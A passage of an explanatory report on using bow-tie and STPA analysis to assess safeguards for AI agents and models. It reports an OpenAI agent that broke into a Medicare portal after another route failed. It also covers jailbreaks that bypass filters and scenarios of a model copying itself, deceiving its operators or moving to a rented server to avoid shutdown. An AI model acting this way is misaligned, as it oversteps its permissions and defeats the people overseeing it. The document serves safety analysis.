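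Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty about a barrier's failure rate. If the engineer stops all 50 planted commands, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. This figure comes from a common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials without a failure to get a 95% upper limit. A company needs about 300 trials without a failure to claim a rate below 1% with the same confidence. Hartsell and colleagues use a different formula, (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives 1.9% for 50 trials without a failure. This is a reasonable best guess, but the upper limit is safer to use for a barrier that protects something valuable.

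Testing each barrier separately does not reveal common-cause failure, so the company should also send the same planted cases through both the filter and the approval step. This requires many cases, because in 100 joint trials independent barriers would both fail about once and barriers with beta = 0.3 about three or four times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1,000 trials the expected numbers are 10 and 35, and independent barriers would be unlikely to both fail 35 times.

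The test should cover the barrier as people use it in practice. CCPS and EI distinguish a barrier's inherent strength, or how well it works as designed, from its condition at a particular time. A trial before launch measures something close to inherent strength. Six months later, the engineer may be paying less attention, and the company may have updated the filter or the agent. CCPS and EI also warn about dashboards that show a barrier as healthy when the last data entry was months or years ago. A company that publishes a failure rate for an AI control should state which version it tested and when.

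Some published figures about safeguards do not measure how many dangerous requests get through. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced the number of biology questions the system handed to a less capable model by about 85%. This matters to doctors and students whose harmless questions used to trigger the safeguard, but it is not evidence that the safeguard catches more dangerous requests. Even a measured failure rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a filter that blocks everything never misses a dangerous request.

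### People who adapt

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, an AI model that Anthropic had just released. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests than before during routine programming.

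On a bow tie, this would be a probability of failure on demand of less than 0.01, but only for the threat of people using that one technique. In the same post, Anthropic calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards) and expects people to find more of them. The post does not give the number of attempts behind the percentage.

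The formula for failure on demand suits a relief valve, but it doesn't suit a filter that people are trying to get past, because they learn from their attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker notices what the filter blocks and tries something else. Once an approach works, the attacker can repeat it and tell others. The filter's failure rate against these people then jumps from 1% to nearly 100% and stays there until the developer notices. A test with a fixed set of prompts cannot predict when the jump will happen.

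Attackers also choose when to try. In the example with good and bad days, 100 dangerous commands spread evenly over the year caused about three top events. If outsiders learned when the company moves its data and sent all their messages on those days, there would be about 30 top events (100 × 0.55 × 0.55).

A jailbreak weakens a barrier more when it works for more tasks and more people can find it. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 that covers both factors, along with how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with their existing tools and how easily they can turn it into a working attack. A jailbreak that works for a single task and takes months of expert effort to find adds few failures. A widely known one that works for almost any task is a common cause of failure, because it disables the filter on every threat line where the filter appears.

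For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest severity. That finding is stronger evidence the longer and harder skilled people searched. Good evidence about a barrier against attackers includes how much time the testers had, what they knew about the barrier, and whether they could change their approach after each failure. The time they took to first get past the barrier is often more informative than the percentage of prompts it blocked.

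An analyst who distrusts a measured failure rate can set it to 1 and recalculate the expected losses. If somebody finds a reliable way past the invented company's filter, the 100 attempts a year lead to 100 × 1 × 0.1 = 10 top events and 0.5 unrecovered losses a year, assuming the engineer and the backups still work as well as before. The company can use these figures to decide whether it would be safe for a few weeks while it repairs the filter.

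Rates are more reliable for threats without an adversary. An engineer who writes an ambiguous instruction, for example, is not trying to get past the approval step. But even without an attacker, an AI agent may try another route to finishing its task if one is closed, so the number of times it runs into a control is not fixed either.

### Reactive barriers have a deadline

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models tried a second route of this kind. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament, reports that the agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public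 and non-public data.

The controls after the breach worked slowly:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
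| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and another 29 to inform the agency. Detection was partly luck. No alarm went off in June, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) explains that OpenAI found the breach during a review of old agent runs prompted by a separate incident in July. OpenAI waited to inform the agency because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for the breach and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

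OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). So the delay seems to have done little harm this time, mainly because of what the agent happened to take.

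A reactive barrier works only if people can detect the problem, decide and act before the harm becomes irreversible. How much time they have depends on the consequence. Once an agent has copied confidential data out of a portal, notifying the owner cannot undo the copying, although it may help the owner warn the people affected. Notification can still prevent someone else from using the same vulnerability, but the deadline for that is the day another attacker finds it, which nobody knows in advance. Until September the agency was unaware of the vulnerability, so it had no reason to look for a second intruder.

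The Australian government now plans penalties for AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents. An entry in a bow tie should state a more exact time limit. "OpenAI notifies the owner within 24 hours of detecting a breach" can be audited, but it would still have allowed the 54 days before detection. A better entry would also limit the time taken to detect a breach.

The invented company's two reactive barriers have very different deadlines. The security team can revoke the agent's credentials to stop further damage, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and no human team could have reacted in that time. Revoking credentials by hand helps only if the agent goes on doing damage for minutes or hours. Restoring a backup allows much more time, but it also has a deadline. If the company keeps its hourly copies for 30 days and the agent deletes customers who order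 once a year, staff may not notice until every copy that contained these customers is gone. The restoration will then fail every time, however reliable the backup software is. The failure rate of one in twenty therefore applies only to losses that staff notice within 30 days. For losses that take longer to notice, the company needs either older copies or a daily check on the number of customer records.

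## What have bow ties of AI risks shown so far?

Researchers drew most of the published bow ties of AI risks to explain the technique or to sort out their own ideas. Five such diagrams appeared between 2022 and 2025. None of them records a real company's controls or gives a failure rate for a barrier. Several mistakes recur across the diagrams. A mistake does little harm in an illustration, but developers may well use these diagrams as templates.

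Two of the diagrams are Koessler and Schuett's cases of the model that copies itself and the users who get around limits on their requests. Gipiškis and colleagues describe one for a model that gives out information on bioweapons. One for losing control of an AI agent comes from Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, who compare ways of modelling AI risks. These four contain the following entries:

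| Top event | Causes | Preventive controls | Consequences | Reactive controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself during or just after training | It has access to training software or extra hardware, or can persuade people to provide it | Cutting the computers off from networks; authorisation by several people | Copies evade the off switch; nobody knows whether any copies remain; nobody notices | Physical access controls; automatic search for copies; incident response plan |
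| Users bypass rate limits | Several accounts; stolen access keys; one key on several devices | Authentication; limits per internet address; limits on devices per key | Users train other models on the answers | Automatic alerts; human review; account suspension |
| A model provides information on making bioweapons | Dangerous training data; no fine-tuning before release | Filtering of training data; red teaming | Someone makes and uses a bioweapon | Identity checks on customers; censoring of outputs |
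| People lose effective control of a powerful agent | Emergent capabilities; rapid self-improvement; deceptive alignment | Red teaming; limits on computing power; interpretability tools | The agent pursues its own goals; it acquires resources; global catastrophe | International shutdown protocols; human oversight; incident response |

In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Interpretability tools help researchers see what happens inside a model. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training to appear to share its developers' goals, but it has different ones.

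The oldest of the five is in *embedding safety in ml development*, a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It is probably the earlier diagram that Koessler and Schuett mention.

### Causes and consequences

A threat has to be enough to cause the top event if no barrier stops it. The causes in the rate-limit diagram come closest to meeting this requirement. Opening several accounts or stealing somebody's key would each be enough. Using one key on several devices would be enough only if the company counts requests per device rather than per key.

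Most of the other causes are conditions. A model with access to spare hardware copies nothing until it uses that access, and dangerous training data helps no one until a user asks the model a question. "No fine-tuning" is a missing barrier, because developers can use fine-tuning, a form of further training, to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Emergent capabilities, which a model acquires without being trained for them, do not necessarily make people lose control of the model.

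The threats in the 2022 post are "optimization" (how hard an AI system pursues a goal) and "influence" (how much it can affect the world). The hazard is misalignment, which means the system's goals differ from what people want. According to the post, a catastrophe requires all three, so neither threat is enough alone. The hazard and the threats are also nearly reversed. A hazard is normally something the organisation wants to keep, and developers want AI systems that pursue goals well and can affect the world, but they don't want misalignment.

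Some of the consequences in the diagrams are not harms to people. In the self-copying diagram, all three consequences are failures of a reactive barrier, either the shutdown or the detection, and the diagram leaves out what the copies might do to people. Without knowing what harm the copies might do, a team cannot judge whether finding one within a week would be soon enough. In the loss-of-control diagram, the consequence "pursues its own goals" nearly restates the top event.

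### Tests and plans in place of barriers

Red teaming appears as a preventive barrier against both the bioweapon information and the loss of control, but it is a test and can't stop the released model from giving a user a recipe. Any protection comes from repairs the developer made after the test. Red teaming is therefore a degradation control, and it belongs on a side line leading to the refusal or filter whose weak spots it finds. Gipiškis and colleagues define a risk management measure broadly enough to include finding risks, so red teaming qualifies as a measure without being a barrier.

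Counting red teaming as a separate barrier can make the estimated risk too low. Touzet and colleagues want developers to estimate a likelihood for each step of a scenario, but red teaming has no probability of failure on demand, because it doesn't operate when a dangerous request arrives. Suppose a developer gives the model's refusal a failure rate of 0.1, which already reflects the repairs made after red teaming, and then enters another 0.1 for the red teaming itself. Multiplying the two gives one failure in 100 dangerous requests, when the developer should expect one in ten.

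According to Gipiškis and colleagues, one red-teaming exercise can also take several experts hundreds of hours, so a developer is unlikely to repeat it in full after every update. The model's refusal may then be weaker after an update than the last test suggested.

Interpretability tools only detect problems. A tool could become part of a barrier if a developer used it to monitor the agent at work, and software paused the agent whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The same limitation applies to identifying power-seeking behaviour, which the 2022 post lists as a preventive measure but says is "not a barrier per se" because it stops nothing.

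The post is better than the later diagrams at explaining how barriers could fail, and it does so for nearly every barrier. For example, limits on computing power become less effective over time as better algorithms achieve more with the same hardware. This degradation factor would be useful in the loss-of-control diagram, where the limit on computing power is the only preventive entry that could stop anything by itself. Koessler and Schuett explain such factors in general but leave them out of their two cases.

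Several reactive entries are parts of a single barrier. In the rate-limit case, the alert detects the problem, the reviewer decides what to do, and the suspension stops the user, so the company has one barrier, although the diagram seems to show three. The suspension has to come before the user has collected enough answers to train a model, because the company cannot take the answers back. The search for copies and the incident response plan likewise need staff to delete what the search finds.

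### Controls on the wrong side

Gipiškis and colleagues list output censoring and identity checks as reactive barriers against a model "providing information" on bioweapons. If "providing" means that a user receives the information, both barriers are preventive. Output censoring acts before the user receives it, as in the virus example, and an identity check can keep a suspicious customer from using the model at all. Once the user has the information, neither barrier reduces the harm much, although the name from an identity check might help the police.

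With both controls on the left, the right-hand side is empty. This correction changes the analysis most, because in the original the developer appears to still have two defences after the information is out.

An analyst can link two diagrams to show both possible top events, the model writing the information and the user receiving it. Hartsell and colleagues describe chains in which a consequence in one bow tie becomes a threat or the top event in the next. "A user receives the instructions" would be a consequence in the first diagram and the top event in the second, with the filter between them. The developer still has only one filter and must count it only once.

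Human oversight belongs on the left side of the loss-of-control diagram, among the preventive barriers, because a person can refuse an agent's action before the agent carries it out. The diagram instead shows it on the right, as a reactive barrier, where it would depend on the control that people have just lost. It therefore fails the test of independence in the same way as the bunds at Buncefield, which the fire disabled.

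Access controls appear on both sides of the self-copying diagram because its top event is vague. Companies copy models routinely, for example to save their progress during training, so the top event has to specify an unwanted copy and where it goes. Suppose a company cuts its training cluster (the linked computers on which it trains the model) off from other networks. This control is preventive if the top event is a copy leaving the cluster, but reactive if the top event is a copy reaching an unapproved machine inside the cluster, because it then keeps the copy from getting any further.

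### What corrected diagrams would look like

With these changes, one path through each diagram might read as follows:

| Top event | Threat | Preventive barriers, in order | Consequence | Reactive barriers, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model reaches an unapproved machine in the training cluster | The model persuades an employee to make the copy | A second employee refuses to authorise it | The copy breaks into other organisations' computers | The cluster has no outside connection; staff find the copy with an automatic search and delete it |
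| A user sends more requests than the company allows | The user opens several accounts | The sign-up system refuses the extra accounts | The user trains a model without safeguards on the answers | Staff receive an alert, review the accounts and suspend them in time |
| A user receives instructions for making a bioweapon | A user asks the model for them | The identity check turns the person away; the model refuses; the output filter withholds the answer | Someone makes and uses the weapon | None belonging to the developer |
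| An agent keeps working after its operators order it to stop | The agent moves its work to a rented server that the operators cannot shut down | A person refuses to approve the rental; the company's network blocks the connection | The agent damages other organisations' systems | The server's owner shuts it down |

These entries are specific enough for someone to test. For instance, the second employee is a weak barrier if the argument that persuaded the first also persuades the second. The model's refusal and the output filter may both fail if the user disguises the request well. Filtering the training data can also count as a barrier against bioweapon requests, provided the developer has checked that the model can't give a useful answer without the filtered material.

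Other organisations may have barriers where the developer has none. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA could refuse a suspicious order. The developer can include this barrier in its diagram but cannot maintain it, just as PocketOS had no control over Railway's disaster backups.

The event "the agent keeps working after an order to stop" is much narrower than "people lose effective control". It leaves out the case where an agent deceives its operators so well that they never give the order, which would need its own diagram. But operators would know when the event had happened. They could also chain the diagrams, because a model that has copied itself to another machine may ignore an order to stop.

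A more specific diagram helps attackers more if they get hold of it, so Koessler and Schuett advise companies to protect some of their bow ties.

Even the corrected versions contain no measurements. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a way to add them. Engineers draw bow ties as views of a larger model of a system's barriers, then use measurements of those barriers to estimate the risk in operation. A developer could do this for an output filter only after agreeing on what counts as a failure, which has proved hard.

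### Thirty-five developers at IBM

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) is the one empirical study of bow ties on AI products. The researchers interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on the risks of products built around AI agents. The most common fields were customer support and information technology, with seven developers each.

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire about the product and rated the relevance of risks from a published catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas. In the interview, which took about an hour, the developers recalled their teams' recent discussions of risk, ranked five of the risks they had rated as relevant, and then drew a bow tie on a shared online whiteboard.

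Each developer chose a ranked risk that their team had already tried to reduce and put it in the middle of the bow tie. The developer then added causes and named the preventive controls the team had applied to each cause. The interviewer asked what had been difficult about each control and what the team had given up for it. The two then did the same for the consequences and the reactive controls. The researchers coded the transcripts by theme and counted how many developers raised each theme.

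Lee and colleagues took the technique from Koessler and Schuett and gave equally loose instructions. They defined a control as anything people could do to prevent the risk or reduce its impact. Some of the catalogue's risks, such as "lack of AI agent transparency", are permanent conditions and could not be top events under the industry's rules. The results are therefore more informative about which controls developers have tried than about which barriers they have.

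The study has other limits:

- All the developers worked for one company, which had an AI ethics board and its own governance software. They had also dealt with risks before, so they were probably more aware of them than most developers.
- The developers described their own controls, and nobody tested whether these worked.
- Each developer chose a risk that the team had tried to reduce, so risks that a team had left alone could not turn up.
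- Lee and colleagues used the bow tie as an aid to interviewing. They did not compare it with a plain list of controls or check whether any product became safer afterwards, so the study cannot show whether bow ties improve safety.

### What the developers had tried

Each bow tie covered a single risk, so a developer who did not mention a control may still use it elsewhere in the product. The counts also combine preventive and reactive controls. The last column shows how the drawing rules apply to what the developers described.

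| Control | Developers (of 35) | Could it be a barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on adaptability, such as a fixed workflow | 15 | Yes, if software enforces the limit |
| Action validation: checking the agent's plans, tool use or results | 14 | Yes, if a failed check holds the action back |
| Ordinary software practice, such as code review, monitoring and backups | 14 | Backups, as part of a restoration; the rest mostly support other barriers |
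| Showing users the agent's steps and sources | 13 | No, but it may help a user notice an error |
| Data-flow sanitization: filtering what enters and leaves the agent | 11 | Yes |
| Access control over data and tools | 9 | Yes, if software enforces it |
| Fewer or more narrowly defined tools | 8 | Yes, if the agent has no other route |
| Approval or revision by a person | 7 | Yes, if the agent has to wait |
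| Easier tasks | 5 | No, but errors become less likely |
| Timeouts | 3 | Yes, against an agent that never finishes |

One developer's agent asked for confirmation before running a function that deleted policies, which is nearly the same as the approval step in the example system. Another developer prevented an agent from using a confidential sales database together with Google Search, because the search engine was not approved to receive that data. This control is well designed because it blocks one specific path and still lets the agent use each tool separately for other work.

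One of the weakest controls was a disclaimer warning users that the agent might be wrong, which its developer called "a crappy solution". Its weakness was clear without a diagram, but a team applying the barrier rules would have had to take the disclaimer off the diagram's main line.

Many of these controls work by reducing the agent's autonomy. A fixed workflow, for example, is predictable because the agent no longer chooses what to do. Twelve developers said that controls reduced performance, and one remarked that the more the team limited the agent's tools, the less valuable it became. Lee and colleagues consider this tension between control and usefulness their central finding. Somebody will later want to loosen a barrier that makes a product less useful, so commercial pressure belongs on the diagram as a degradation factor.

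### Controls that run on language models

Developers' most common concern about the controls themselves was inconsistency, which worried 17 of the 35. Many of the controls run on language models. In action validation, for example, a second model may judge whether the first has done its job, and some input and output filters also use language models. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can judge the same case differently on different occasions. The control then has the same unpredictability it was meant to contain. One developer called such a check "another point of failure".

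That is a little too pessimistic, because a check that misses some bad actions still stops the others. If the misses were purely random, the developer could catch most of them by running the check several times, but this would also cause more false alarms.

But the misses may not be random. If the checking model has the same weaknesses as the agent, or the same malicious text misleads both, it will approve the same bad actions each time, and three checks will still miss 30%. Developers should therefore worry more about whether the checking model makes the same mistakes as the agent than about whether it always gives the same answer. An extra check can also do harm, for instance if people trust it and stop looking closely.

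Some controls consist only of instructions to the agent. Developers often write an "agent policy" into the prompt, the text that instructs the model, to set out which data the agent may share or whose permissions it must respect. Eight developers named violations of such policies as a risk, and one said "the constraints are not really constraints". In bow tie terms, a rule in a prompt is a procedure, like a sign on a machine warning workers to keep their hands out. The rule becomes a barrier when separate software blocks the forbidden action regardless of the model's output. Two teams could both report "access control" but have very different protection if one relies on a prompt and the other on separate software.

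Thirteen developers found that mature controls did not exist yet, and the controls that did exist often covered only part of a product. One developer could not provide a backup for every tool, and two others said some of their agents' actions could not be undone. Six said their controls reduced a risk without removing it. One of them had a validator with too little training in the product's field to judge reliably whether the agent's explanations matched its recommendations.

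Ten developers struggled to assess risks. The developer of an agent for legal and compliance work saw "almost no way" to say whether an answer was correct. Another needed test cases from a client, who could not supply enough. Being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones is a more basic problem than a small sample, because nobody can then count how often a validator fails, and the barrier is not auditable. Developers could start by measuring controls on actions such as deletions, which are easier to check than legal advice because a record either still exists or doesn't.

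Even a control that works can be under someone else's authority. Fifteen developers said they had limited ownership of risks in components that other teams had built or that they saw as outside their job. One team's agent depended on a tool with a known vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that owned the tool. The first team could draw a barrier around the tool on its own bow tie, but the diagram would not show who had the authority to order the repair, or whether the tool's owners knew how much the agent relied on it.

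## How does STPA work, step by step?

STPA starts with the questions about authority and knowledge that a bow tie does not answer. It is based on a model of accidents that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed for systems that depend on software and the people who supervise it.

### Safety as a problem of control

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a tank that bursts under pressure after moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, weakening the wall. To prevent such accidents, engineers make the parts stronger or put barriers between one failure and the next, and bow tie analysis is based on the same idea.

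In some accidents, however, every part works as intended. A car rental company in Washington State installed anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. On a ferry, the cars moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a system is safe as long as its behaviour stays within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor or a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when the system's controls do not enforce these constraints. A part may have broken, but the design may also have been wrong, two sound parts may have interacted badly, or a manager may not have known what was happening in the plant.

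People and machines enforce constraints through control loops, which have five elements:

- The controller is the person, team or program that makes the decisions.
- The controlled process is whatever the controller directs, such as a machine, another program or other people.
- A control action is a command from the controller to the process.
- Feedback is information about the process that reaches the controller.
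- The process model is what the controller believes about the state of the process. A program keeps it in stored values. In a person, engineers usually call it a mental model.

A controller chooses its commands based on its process model, so an error in that model can lead to a dangerous command even if the controller otherwise works correctly. The Mars Polar Lander's software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs triggered these sensors, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

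In Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), risk depends on "the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints", not on the probability and severity of failures. This approach is very different from bow tie calculations and lets analysts assess a new system with no accident record. But Leveson gives no scale for this power, so analysts who disagree about whether a control is powerful enough can't settle the matter with a number.

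### An explosion in which the safety devices worked

Leveson's main example in that paper is the explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014. Operators were restarting part of the plant after a routine replacement of the catalyst, the pellets that speed up the chemical reaction. They first had to warm the reactors with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* contains a timeline of the evening:

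| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The operator starts to circulate the ethylbenzene |
| 20:56 | The operator decides to start heating |
| 21:28 | The operator adds more heat because the temperature is rising too slowly |
| 22:16 | An automatic protection system closes the gas outlet |
| 22:48 | A temperature alarm sounds, and the explosions follow within half a minute |

The ethylbenzene had begun to react with the catalyst, releasing heat and gas, and no one had noticed. Designers and operators had thought this reaction impossible. Shell had tested for it in 1977 and found no reaction, but the composition of the catalyst had changed since then and Shell had not repeated the test.

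The liquid in one vessel then rose above its limit, and the protection system closed the outlet to the flare, a burner for waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended. But gas also had to leave through that outlet, so the pressure kept rising, faster than the relief valves were designed to handle. The explosions injured two people and threw debris up to 800 metres.

A bow tie could easily miss this conflict. Closing the outlet is a good barrier against liquid in the flare, and venting gas is a good barrier against a bursting reactor. The two barriers would probably be on different diagrams, and neither diagram would show that closing the outlet also stops the venting.

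Leveson explains the operators' decision to add heat, which seems reckless in hindsight, by their process model. They had never restarted this unit after a change of catalyst, a job that comes up only every three or four years. They expected alarms and fluctuating readings during a restart. The control system did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and there were too few sensors to detect the hottest spots. As far as the operators could tell, the reactor was warming up too slowly, so adding heat was the obvious remedy.

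Leveson's statement that none of the physical controls failed before the reactor burst may be slightly too strong. The control system reset the protection after an earlier alarm that evening but not after the later one, and the investigators could not establish why. Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, attributes this to the operator, who did not reset the protection once the liquid had returned to its normal level. On either account, the reset that should have reopened the outlet did not happen.

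The official investigation was more critical of the operators. The Dutch Safety Board's report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, 2015), concluded that they had good reasons to stop the process, could have done so, and were wrong to continue after it had passed critical limits. Leveson points out, as the Board does, that their work instructions gave some of these limits incorrectly or not at all, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

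Leveson worked from the Board's report and had to make assumptions about parts of Shell's organisation. Her analysis explains a known accident well, but it cannot show that anyone using STAMP would have predicted it. She analyses past accidents with CAST, a method based on STAMP. STPA applies the same model to accidents that have not happened yet, in four steps.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

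A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing these people, asking what each one values, and turning every answer into a loss. Examples of losses include injuries, damaged property, leaked data and a ruined reputation.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard, but the wind that could carry the material to a town is not, because the plant's engineers can't control the wind.

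Hazards describe the system as a whole, so "brake failure" is a cause and not a hazard. A hazard also has to be a state that nobody wants, which rules out "aircraft in flight". The hazard in the invented company's bow tie, an AI agent with write access to the live customer database, is not a hazard in STPA because the company wants the agent to have this access. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, since the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means.

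A constraint is a condition that must hold to prevent a hazard. Analysts usually write one by inverting the hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". Other constraints cover what must happen if the hazard occurs.

One constraint for AI, from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. This is a sensible aim, but nobody could check it without a way to compare safeguards with capabilities. The later steps of STPA are meant to turn such general constraints into specific ones.

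For the invented company, two losses are enough:

- L-1: The company permanently loses customer records.
- L-2: The company cannot serve its customers.

L-2 is easy to overlook. PocketOS got its database back but had a 30-hour outage, and the invented company's bow tie has no consequence of that kind. Two hazards can lead to these losses:

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| H-1: Records that the company needs are missing from the live database or wrong [L-1, L-2] | SC-1: The live database must contain every record that the company needs, without errors [H-1] |
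| H-2: The company has no recent, intact copy of the live records [L-1, L-2] | SC-2: The company must always have an intact copy that is at most an hour old [H-2] |

The codes in brackets link each hazard to the losses it can cause and each constraint to the hazard it should prevent. H-2 does no harm on an ordinary day, but in the worst case the disk with the live database breaks.

The company also needs a constraint that applies after something has gone wrong. SC-3 could require staff to notice missing or wrong records and restore them before the last good copy expires [H-1].

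### Step 2: the control structure

The control structure is a map of the system's control loops. Controllers with more authority are higher up. Commands go down and feedback goes up. The map shows who can give which commands, regardless of the cables or networks that carry them, but not whether anyone will obey.

A part of a system can be both a controller and a controlled process. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI can have both roles. In the example, the agent controls the database and the engineer controls the agent.

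Leveson and Thomas use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. For instance, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs the speed of the wheels to detect one. If the design does not include a signal for wheel speed, the analyst has found a flaw.

For the invented company, this gives the following control structure, assuming that the engineer sees the agent's own summary of each command:

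| Controller | Control actions | Information needed | Feedback available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Assigns tasks to the agent; approves or refuses destructive commands | What a command will change, and in which database | The agent's summary of the command |
| Security team | Revokes the agent's credentials; issues new ones | Whether the agent is doing damage; what else uses the credentials | None, unless a colleague calls |
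| Filter | Withholds messages from the agent | Whether a message contains a hidden instruction | The text of the message, but nothing about past misses |
| Agent | Reads, adds, changes and deletes records | What the engineer wants; which database it is connected to | The database's replies and error messages |
| Backup program | Copies the database every hour | Whether the copy is complete and the records are correct | A notice that the copying has finished |

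The security team's row already shows a problem, because the team can stop the agent but has no regular way to find out what it is doing. The bow tie could have revealed this only if somebody had asked how the team would detect a problem. The last row shows a smaller gap. The backup program has no information about whether the records are correct, so it would keep copying damaged ones until the last good copy expired.

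Leveson's map of the Moerdijk plant continues up through the plant's management to Shell's headquarters and the government. The invented company could likewise extend its map to include the manager who sets the engineer's deadlines, since that manager is also a controller. If the manager sees only the number of finished tasks, the feedback won't show that the engineer has started to rush the approvals. For the IBM team whose agent depended on another team's faulty tool, a map like this would show whether anyone had authority over both teams.

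Beginners often worry about whether to label something a command or feedback. Leveson and Thomas think mislabeling rarely matters much, because a command labeled as feedback will come up again in step 4.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and in the worst conditions. There are four types:

- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires.
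- The controller gives a command that causes a hazard.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command ends too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas call this list "provably complete", which is true only of the types. The analyst still has to think of the contexts in which each command would be dangerous, and may miss some.

Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because nobody would build a system with a command that was always dangerous. It must describe the actual situation, not the controller's information about it. For example, "The brake controller brakes during a normal takeoff" is a correct entry. If the controller brakes because it has wrongly registered a landing, that incorrect information is a cause and belongs in step 4 instead.

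Analysts also make an entry when a safeguard exists. Aircraft may have a second braking system, but in the worst case it fails too.

The next table applies the four types to the engineer's approval and the security team's revocation of credentials:

| Type | Engineer's approval | Security team's revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The engineer does not approve a command that would correct wrong records in the live database [H-1] | UCA-4: The team does not revoke the credentials while the agent is damaging live records [H-1] |
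| Given | UCA-2: The engineer approves a deletion that will remove live records the company needs [H-1] | UCA-5: The team revokes the credentials when the backup program uses the same ones [H-2] |
| Wrong time | UCA-3: The engineer approves a deletion too late, after customers on the list have placed new orders [H-1] | UCA-6: The team revokes the credentials too late, when the agent has already finished a mass deletion [H-1] |
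| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because a single approval has no duration | UCA-7: The team ends the revocation too soon, while the message that misled the agent is still in its files [H-1] |

The bow tie already covers UCA-2. UCA-1 and UCA-5 are less obvious because caution causes the harm. An engineer who refused every command would count as a perfect barrier on the bow tie, but wrong records would stay in the database. In UCA-5, one protective measure disables another, much as the closed outlet did at Moerdijk.

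Leveson and Thomas advise checking every entry marked "not applicable". If the company added a button that approves all similar commands for the rest of the day, an approval would have a duration, so it could last too long.

These tables grow quickly. Baumgart and Punnekkat's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* applies STPA to a quarry with driverless vehicles. One command, "Approve Checkout", transfers control of a vehicle from the central software to a person with a remote control. If the software sends this approval without a request, the vehicle may move with no controller connected. The researchers found 15 unsafe control actions in their first session, although they had simplified the system.

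The analyst inverts an unsafe control action to get a constraint on the controller. For UCA-2, the engineer must not approve a deletion that will remove live records the company needs. The engineer presumably knows this already, so to find out what would help, the analyst has to ask why a sensible person might approve such a deletion anyway.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario describes how an unsafe control action could happen, or why a correct command might have no effect. A controller may give an unsafe command because it has broken down, because it follows a bad rule, because another controller has given it a bad command, or because its process model is false. In that last case, the analyst asks whether the feedback was wrong, late or misread, or whether the designers never provided any.

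Leveson and Thomas want complete scenarios, because a list of single causes, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power", does not show how causes combine.

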